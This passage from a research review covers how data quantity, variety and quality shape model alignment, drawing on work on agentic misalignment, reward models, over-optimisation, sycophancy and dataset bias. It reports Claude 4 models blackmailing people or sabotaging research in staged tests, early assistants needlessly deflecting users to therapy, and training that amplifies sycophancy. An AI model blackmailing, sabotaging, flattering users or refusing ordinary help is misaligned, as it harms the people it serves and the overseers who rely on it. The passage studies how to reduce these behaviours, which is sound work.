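| 24,000 | 2 | 53.78 | 55.16 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 54.67 | 55.89 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 55.30 | 57.50 |

Song and colleagues found that adding answers per prompt helped more than adding prompts. In all six combinations of model, method and subject they report, 3,000 prompts with four answers each led to higher scores than 24,000 prompts with two each, despite using a quarter as many ranked answers. They suggest that a few prompts are enough to activate what a model has already learned, and that more answers help it learn finer distinctions.

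The result is weaker evidence about variety than it seems. Other language models wrote the additional answers and a reward model ranked them, so no person made the extra judgements. The best of four answers is also likely to be better than the best of two, so longer lists would improve quality as well as variety. Finally, the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar situations, where a wide range of training prompts should matter most.

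Variety among the prompts still helped somewhat. The researchers measured variety by counting distinct short word sequences, and scores rose roughly linearly with this measure. New prompts selected for little overlap with the existing ones helped more than ones chosen at random.

### Refusals without reasons

In Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research, and more of the usual training data had not prevented this. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, the behaviour had spread from training on other skills, or the safety training had left a gap.

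The researchers attributed the model's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. When it was given a company's email system and threatened with replacement, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. If this explanation is right, training on thousands more polite chats would have done little good.

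The team tried the obvious remedy of training on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI declined. In one, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats learns that staff want it to sabotage a rival system. It refuses, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity. Training on these transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three staged temptations only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right decision in a situation very similar to the tests.

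The team then improved the answers. Claude wrote them under instructions to, for example, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The team deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. In the resulting transcripts, the assistant resisted the temptation and also discussed its obligations. In one, it explained that altering performance data would be falsification, acknowledged that the measure used to judge it was unfair, and planned to object through proper channels.

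The best version of these instructions reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%. Some of the comparisons were repeated with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. Increasing the better data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced the rate further, to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This makes sense, because a bare refusal could have many motives, including obedience, fear of being caught and dislike of that particular task, and an explanation rules some of them out. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of explanation. The best instructions also told the model to follow established rules and defer to human decisions, so the improved answers contained different values as well as more reasoning. "Reasoning" here means the explanation the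 model gives openly, since the team had switched off its private reasoning.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A model trained on situations that resemble the test may learn how to behave only in those situations. The team therefore made a different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, the user runs computer security for a power grid. Attackers are moving faster than the staff can approve countermeasures, and the user asks how much of the network a program may affect without human approval. The assistant explains why it should not set that limit, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests responding faster with measures that are easy to reverse.

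Three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the staged temptations as 85 million tokens of the improved refusals.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Correct refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

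The model trained on advice also scored best overall on an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of refusals. Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the staged scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

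The ablation described earlier suggests that the advice dataset succeeded because of its answers rather than its unfamiliar setting. When the answers were not rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's written principles for the model), the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the 22% with no added data, so changing who faces the dilemma had almost no effect without good answers.

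Google DeepMind has done a partial check from outside Anthropic. It trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar advice and tested it on staged temptations, long conversations with an adversarial questioner, and other situations unlike the training data. The model improved mildly to significantly on all the safety tests, mostly without losing capability.

### Documents and stories

Anthropic's team also tried training on synthetic documents, including text about the constitution and fiction about AIs that behave well. A large, carefully made mixture of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many showed nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user.

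The amount of text mattered more here than it had for advice. A corpus of over 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million. The type of text also mattered. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories described the character's thoughts and motives, and often showed it coping calmly with criticism or setting boundaries. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether these details were necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

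Fiction about friendly AIs had much less effect in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments than Anthropic's stories did. This may be because Anthropic's stories were written to fit a detailed set of principles and explained the characters' decisions. The models and tests also differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

The team rewrote the same material as questions and answers to test whether documents worked better than conversations. Documents were better for teaching facts about the constitution, but the two formats were much closer on open-ended questions about values. Google DeepMind likewise found that training on documents taught its model to state the desired traits before it reliably displayed them. Its team spent many weeks on document training without good results, and often damaged the model's other abilities.

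OpenAI found little benefit from documents after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The benefit lasted in Anthropic's experiments, perhaps because their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness.

### More varied environments

Variety also helped in reinforcement learning, where an environment is a task with a way of scoring the model's attempt. Anthropic's basic safety environments covered many topics but usually had the same form, a harmful request from a user with few or no instructions from the developer. The team left each request unchanged and added more complex instructions, some of which included a reason why helping might be acceptable. It also gave the model tools that were of no use for the task.

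Misconduct on the staged temptations then fell faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results. It is still notable because the model never had to use the added tools. Their presence alone may have stopped the model from associating good conduct only with plain chats.

### One dataset, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give an example of how identical demonstrations can teach different values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of synthetic documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to valuing affordability, while the other attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed these preferences.

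The researchers tested the copies on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first preferred cheaper and more accessible art, clothing and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four training runs. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so both kinds of data contributed.

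A little probability theory explains why extra conversations about cheese could not have resolved the ambiguity. Write $V$ for affordability, $W$ for liking American things, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the examples. For an ideal learner choosing between the two values,

$$\frac{P(V \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(W \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(W)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid V)}{P(x_i \mid W)}$$

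If both values predict an example equally well, its factor in the product is 1, so no number of such examples changes the odds. The documents have already set the starting odds, $P(V)/P(W)$.

Suppose the documents favour affordability by 100 to 1, and a few new examples show the assistant choosing an expensive American cheese over a cheap foreign one. If each example is ten times as probable under $W$, two of them make the odds even and a third makes them 10 to 1 in favour of $W$. Language models are not ideal learners, but Baines and colleagues found a similar effect when a few conflicting examples reversed a model's behaviour. A small dataset can therefore have a large effect, good or bad, if its examples distinguish between the possible motives.

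### Fewer demonstrations, more documents

The researchers then applied the method to the agentic misalignment tests. They wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence. They trained two open models on documents about the specification, then on short conversations that followed it.

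| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither documents alone nor demonstrations alone came close to these results. The demonstrations were single exchanges without tools, so the tests were harder than ones that closely resemble the training data.

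In the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that these tests used models already trained as assistants. The standard method adds the documents before that training. A commenter thought the order could matter a great deal, because a model that already has an identity might infer which traits its developers want to see and pretend to have them.

Li and colleagues held the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every amount than models given only ordinary fine-tuning. With document training, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to match ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen3-32B needed 60 times fewer. When the demonstrations included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B needed about 10 times fewer.

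These savings exclude the documents. If a demonstration averaged 500 tokens, 80,000 of them would total 40 million tokens, about as much text as the documents. Using the documents to cut the number of demonstrations fortyfold would then barely reduce the total amount of text. The practical benefit depends on whether a developer finds documents easier to produce and check than demonstrations.

The advantage also disappeared on Qwen3-32B with the largest amounts of training data. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning reached a misalignment rate near zero, as the combined method did, so we can't tell from this test which is better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may add little to large-scale training on reasoning. They ran this comparison with only one training seed.

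### Rules and explanations

Developers disagree about whether to give a model detailed rules or to explain the values behind them. Explanations might help the model handle cases that no rule covers. But values can be vague, and more detailed rules cover more cases directly.

Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for each, and a third split each rule into many narrower ones. The two longer versions were the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three. Both longer versions led to less misconduct than the rules alone.

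Explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5-32B this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

A study of Chinese moral norms appears to support training on rules. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, collected 257,609 concrete rules of behaviour based on China's official "core socialist values". They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on examples built from these rules, and others on comparable examples built only from the names of the values. Training on the rule-based examples led to higher scores on a Chinese test of moral judgement, by 2.97 points for one model and 12.82 for the other.

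The two studies are compatible, because naming a value doesn't explain it. A model can't work out from the word "honesty" alone whether to reveal a friend's secret, but it can from a specific rule or a paragraph of reasons. The studies also measured different things, moral judgements in the Chinese test and behaviour under temptation in the study by Li and colleagues.

Neither rules nor explanations guarantee good behaviour in cases that the demonstrations leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this with the charter for assigning trading crews. Their documents covered all seven clauses, but the later demonstrations required only five. The model learned those five perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, document training raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion. The improvement was smaller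 when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with the same amount of general description.

An experiment with an invented programming language had a worse result. Documents about the language described eight rules, but the demonstrations used only four. As fine-tuning continued, the models followed the other four less often. The experiment tested programming conventions, not ethics, but it shows that demonstrations of some rules can weaken a model's knowledge of others.

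### Quantity, variety and quality

The strongest results here come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and both used Anthropic's own tests. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with two classes of Claude model and say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Li and colleagues used two models of the same size for the agentic tests. Scores near zero leave little room to detect further improvement.

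More data helped when the data were already informative. Nearly tripling the number of reasoned refusals reduced the misalignment rate from about 3% to 1%, and the benefit of documents was still growing at 350 million tokens. But 30 million tokens of correct but poorly explained refusals helped less than 3 million tokens of good advice. A larger dataset seems most useful when it adds examples that the model could not already predict from the rest.

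The experiments provide less clear evidence about variety. The best evidence comes from adding tools and instructions while keeping the users' requests the same. The variety that matters for conduct probably includes situations in which tempting alternatives lead to different actions, as well as harmless cases that look dangerous. Adding many new topics in the same format may not provide either kind of case.

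Quality had the largest effect in the Claude experiments, mainly because answers were rewritten. But a person or a model has to judge which answers are better. When Kutasov and colleagues selected refusals with the preference model that Anthropic then used to score outputs in training, the result was worse than with the simpler filter. They believe the preference model could not identify good behaviour in these situations. If so, selecting more examples with it would only have repeated its errors.

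## Preference data and reward models

Preference data record which of two answers someone liked better. They are useful for teaching qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define, such as tact. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and its scores guide later training, so any mistake it learns can affect the system's behaviour on every topic.

### From comparisons to scores

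*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic applied this method to an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. The main dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

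The reward model reads a prompt and a response and produces a single number, $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the scores of two responses into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that A is preferred to B is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

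Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ across comparisons. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and 1.31 if it gave a 27% chance.

A developer can use the finished reward model without any further training, by having the assistant write $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-$n$ sampling. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the assistant itself to maximise

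$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the assistant before this training and $\pi$ is the assistant after it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the probabilities of the assistant's answers have changed. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for this change, which makes the assistant less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well.

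### What ten times the data buys

Bai and colleagues trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score. For helpfulness data, accuracy roughly followed

$$0.72 + 0.015 \log c + 0.007 \log m$$

where $c$ is the number of comparisons divided by 80,000 and $m$ is the number of parameters divided by 100 billion. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but its other formulas use natural logarithms. On that reading, ten times as many comparisons add $0.015 \times \ln 10 = 0.0345$, or about 3.5 percentage points. With base-10 logarithms, the gain would be only 1.5 points. On either reading, a tenfold increase in data is worth about twice as much as a tenfold increase in model size.

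If the logarithm in the formula is natural, a reward model with 100 billion parameters would be right 72% of the time with 80,000 comparisons and 75.5% with 800,000. Reaching 90% would take about 13 billion comparisons, but the formula can't be relied on that far beyond the tested range.

Accuracy improved less predictably when the training data also included red-teaming comparisons. Bai and colleagues think this is because those comparisons come from a very different distribution. On a separate dataset about summaries, accuracy changed sharply between models with a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, so the fit describes one dataset and is not a general law.

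Changing the composition of the data could have a much larger effect than these small gains. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and one trained mainly on harmlessness did equally badly at picking the more helpful response. Training on a mixture largely solved the problem, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions.

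Another experiment used two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from conversations with an early model. The other was split evenly among conversations with that model, a version that used best-of-$n$ sampling, and versions already trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. The answers in the mixture were both more varied and better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quality.

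In addition, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the labelled data at one stage. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, and agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model. The higher agreement with the model would be expected if training averages out some of the individual workers' random errors.

### Fifteen million forum preferences

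In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers, far more than any team could afford to label by hand. The pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair contained two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes was treated as the preferred answer. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the team measured their Bradley-Terry loss on 12 tests from other sources.

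| What the test measures | Example | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of deceptive features | Rejecting a well-written answer that contains a factual error or misses the question | Loss fell at every model size |
| Objective knowledge | Choosing the correct solution to a mathematics or coding problem | Loss fell consistently in the 72-billion-parameter model, on some tests in the 7-billion one, and on none in the smallest |
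| Subjective preference | Predicting which answer people or GPT-4 liked better | No downward trend at any size, and sometimes a rise |

The improvement in detecting deceptive features matters for conduct because a model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to produce polished falsehoods if the reward model gives them high scores. In the objective tests, more data helped with hard questions only if the model was large enough. The earlier accuracy formula leaves out this interaction because it adds the effects of data and model size separately.

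Wang and colleagues attribute the flat results on subjective tests mainly to style. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It reached 82% accuracy on pairs where voters had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. More data gradually improved accuracy on the pairs where the shorter answer had won, without reducing it on the others. The model therefore became less influenced by style, while many of the people and AI judges behind the subjective tests still favoured long, heavily formatted answers.

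To check this explanation, the researchers added length and formatting to the formula that predicts each preference, so that style no longer distorted the comparison between models. The largest model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, which suggests that style had hidden a benefit of model size. But more training data still did not help. The explanation fits the expert-labelled test particularly badly, because controlling for style hardly changed the results there and more data still brought no benefit. Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect that forum voters' preferences conflict with those of the test judges in other ways.

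That suspicion is plausible, because votes on a programming answer reflect whether it worked, and more of them would not show how much warmth someone wants from a chatbot. The AI judge's instructions also matter. When the 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among a chatbot's answers, its results on a test whose judge was told to value concise answers improved until about 10 million preference pairs. On a test whose judge was simply asked which answer people would prefer, its results peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

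The source of the votes mattered more than the range of topics. When reward models were each trained on 800,000 pairs from one site, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on one general test, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%, so mathematics questions were evidently enough to teach a model much of what makes an answer good by the standard of these tests.

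A less encouraging result from the same study is that 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on larger preference datasets were worse at identifying the less harmful of two responses. Across three public datasets, accuracy was 72.7% with 7,000 comparisons, 69.7% with 100,000 and 62.9% with 800,000. Starting from the forum-trained model raised each figure by only about a point. The differences in accuracy don't prove that size was the cause, because the datasets also differ in origin and another safety test showed no such decline.

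### Five measures of trustworthiness

A better reward model is useful only if training with it improves the assistant. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), using four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses. They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning with a reward model and another by direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

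| Measure | Average change after preference training | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Negligible | None |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Rose by 150% | Imitation |
| Failure to recognise wrong acts | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with reinforcement learning and 40.3% with direct optimization | Both stages contributed |
| Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | Fell by 25% | Imitation |
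| Disclosure of private information | Rose by 12% | Preference training after imitation |

The 31% improvement in ethics that Li and colleagues report is relative. In absolute terms, the models recognised about 17 to 19 more of every 100 wrong acts. They still missed more than a third of simple cases from ETHICS, such as looking at another student's paper during an exam.

Even this improvement may not reflect better moral knowledge. In the ethics test, the model had to answer yes or no to whether each of 983 acts was wrong, and the correct answer was always yes. In the stereotype test, answering yes meant agreeing with a prejudiced statement. A model that became more inclined to say yes would therefore improve on the ethics test and get worse on the stereotype test, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found. Including harmless acts in the ethics test would have helped to distinguish better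 judgement from a habit of saying yes.

The researchers suggest that the helpfulness data made models more likely to agree with users, which would explain the higher agreement with stereotypes. They offer a similar explanation for the privacy test results. In that test, a user supplied phone numbers or other details, said they were private, and then asked for them. Models trained to be helpful became more likely to provide the details.

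Toxicity changed little overall, for a simpler reason. About 5.7% of the chosen responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen responses taught the models some toxic language, and comparing those responses with the rejected ones then discouraged it.

The study compared models before and after preference training but did not vary the number of comparisons, so it can't show whether more preference data would have made the losses larger or smaller. The models are also small by current standards. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models but did not test this.

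### Why pushing too hard backfires

Earlier in Anthropic's project, many assistants recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimized too heavily for the harmlessness score. Refusing or deflecting is an easy way to score well on red-teaming prompts. Because crowdworkers had selected the more harmful response at each turn, the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Collecting more comparisons in the same way would have left the same gap.

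This is an example of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality that the score is supposed to measure declines. To see how it happens, suppose the score is true quality plus an error. A developer who selects the highest-scoring answers selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to flatter the answer. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, each extra point of score brings on average

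$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

points of quality. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of quality, this comes to 0.8. The score then exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, attribute the actual decline in answer quality mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that raters saw, so the reward model learns to favour length. Reinforcement learning then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the score continues to rise even though the extra length no longer helps.

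Measuring this with people would have required a great many labels. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained other reward models on those labels, and optimised against them. For best-of-$n$ sampling, true quality followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where quality has risen by $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Beyond $d = \alpha/\beta$, the optimised answers are worse than the original ones. Halving $\beta$ would double both the distance to the peak and the improvement there.

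More data raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation, although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not change with data size in a simple way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons did not improve true quality over one pass, but a single pass through four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

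A later experiment gives a clearer rule for data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The highest true reward they could reach closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model, this explained 99.2% of the variation. A formula with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in direct proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. Both of the better formulas imply steeply diminishing returns.

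The slow growth resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9. More comparisons let a reward model choose reliably among more candidates, but each extra candidate improves the result by less.

Aouad and colleagues also derive how far a developer should optimise. The permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it can rise by about 2.3 when the data increases tenfold. In best-of-$n$ sampling, that means choosing from about ten times as many answers. Optimising less would waste some of the data's value, and optimising more would risk a decline.

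The same formula still fitted well when the researchers added enough random error to change about a third of the labels. However, they didn't use human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training an assistant.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

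### Why shared preferences don't average out

In the experiments where a model supplied the labels, the labels were correct by definition, apart from any noise the researchers added. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out the gap between what human raters choose and what they want. If raters share a preference for something undesirable, their labels contain a systematic error, and a reward model trained on more of those labels learns the error more accurately.

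The best-documented case is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research that found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. That research also found that raters in existing human preference data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Raters can also reward falsehood in less obvious ways. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with broken web links.

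Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. If reinforcement learning reaches the ideal solution to its objective, the probability of each answer $y$ becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ now stands for $1/\lambda$, the strength of optimisation. Training makes sycophancy more common whenever the agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than the answers that correct the user.

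Suppose a user states something false and the assistant can either agree or correct the error. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score advantage of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Ideal training would then multiply the odds of agreement by $e^{0.20\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty for departing from the original model. An assistant that originally agreed 30% of the time would agree 34% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 76% of the time at $\beta = 10$. A $\beta$ of 10 is not extreme, since Li and colleagues used a reinforcement learning penalty of 0.05, equivalent to $\beta = 20$, although a real training run may stop short of the ideal solution.

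More comparisons would not help here. With 100 comparisons, the estimate of 55% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the reward model might not learn the preference for agreement. With a million, the standard error is 0.05 points, and the reward model will almost certainly learn it.

The effect also depends on how often the assistant agreed with the false claim before training. If it originally agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same training at $\beta = 10$ would raise the figure to 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues note more generally that when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, there is little sycophancy to amplify. In their experiments, agreement often received higher scores, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also cite reports from deployed systems that attribute similar problems to giving too much weight to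 users' short-term preferences.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two answers cannot separate "better" from "more agreeable". This is right about adding labels from raters who prefer agreeable answers, but too strong for comparisons in general, because a rater who checks the facts and picks the correct answer does separate the two. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the raters' bias determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, so comparisons from raters who reliably favour corrections would reduce it.

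The forum experiment shows that more data can remove the part of such a bias that exceeds the voters' own. Voters on Stack Exchange somewhat preferred longer answers, but the reward models initially favoured length much more strongly. Training on additional pairs reduced this excess. It would not be expected to remove the voters' own preference for length, since reproducing that preference helped the models predict the votes.

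Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of collecting more of the same labels. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training, and it keeps the assistant as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a modest set of accurate labels could help more with this than another million ordinary preferences.

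## When larger datasets strengthen bias

Developers often enlarge a dataset by collecting more of the web, and the new pages may be worse than the old ones. A larger dataset can also reinforce a majority's view over a minority's. A model can treat a loose association in its data almost as a rule. Later training may remove the insults from the model's answers but leave the underlying prejudice.

### Hateful text in a larger crawl

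LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en are public collections of images paired with their alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image. They contain 400 million and 2.32 billion pairs respectively, all from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million descriptions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger one. They scored each with pysentimiento, an open-source program that rates text from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language, and flagged any description that scored above 0.5 on at least one of the three.

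The program flagged 0.298% of the smaller sample and 0.344% of the larger one, a relative increase of 15%. The paper's main figure of 12% is more cautious because it compares the low end of the larger sample's margin of error with the high end of the smaller sample's. At the sampled rates, the number of flagged descriptions would rise from about 1.2 million in the full smaller dataset to about 8 million in the full larger one.

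Chance can't explain the difference, but the number of pairs may not be the cause. LAION's builders used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to discard poor matches. They lowered the minimum score from 0.30 for the smaller set to 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and suspect that the larger crawl drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the web. A larger dataset with the 0.30 minimum and the same mix of sites might have shown no increase.

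Because the flagged share is so small, even rare mistakes by the detector matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless description in every thousand, these errors would make up about a third of all flagged descriptions. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the audit, includes a joke asking readers to tell a man to burn his trousers, which scored 0.517 for aggression, enough to be flagged. The researchers recommend repeating the audit with other detectors.

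LAION's safety filter checked only the images. Among image-text pairs that passed it at the recommended setting, about 0.24% had text that the classifier pysentimiento rated as hateful. Some of this text described sexual violence against women, although the accompanying images were inoffensive.

### Faces labelled as criminals

The same preprint tested whether models trained on the larger set treated people worse. OpenCLIP, an open-source project, had released models trained on each dataset, all with the same architecture and 428 million parameters. The researchers gave these models 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, all showing people with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. For each face, the model chose the best match among eight descriptions. One was "a photo of a human being", and the others replaced "human being" with animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief,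 criminal or suspicious person.

| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private set, 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose from 73.9% to 75.4% between the two LAION models, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen an improvement.

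A follow-up, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, covered 14 models and found that the direction of the effect depended on model size. In the large architecture, the move to the larger dataset raised the rate of "criminal" labels by 65 points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In two smaller architectures, each with about 150 million parameters, the rate fell by 20 and 47 points. (The paper writes these changes as percentages, but the preprint's figures suggest that they are percentage points.)

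The paper does not explain this split. Perhaps only the larger model had the capacity to learn fainter associations from the extra data. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this idea. It found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets more closely reproduced the structure of people's judgements of character from faces, including their subtler biases. But a difference in capacity would not explain why the smaller models improved.

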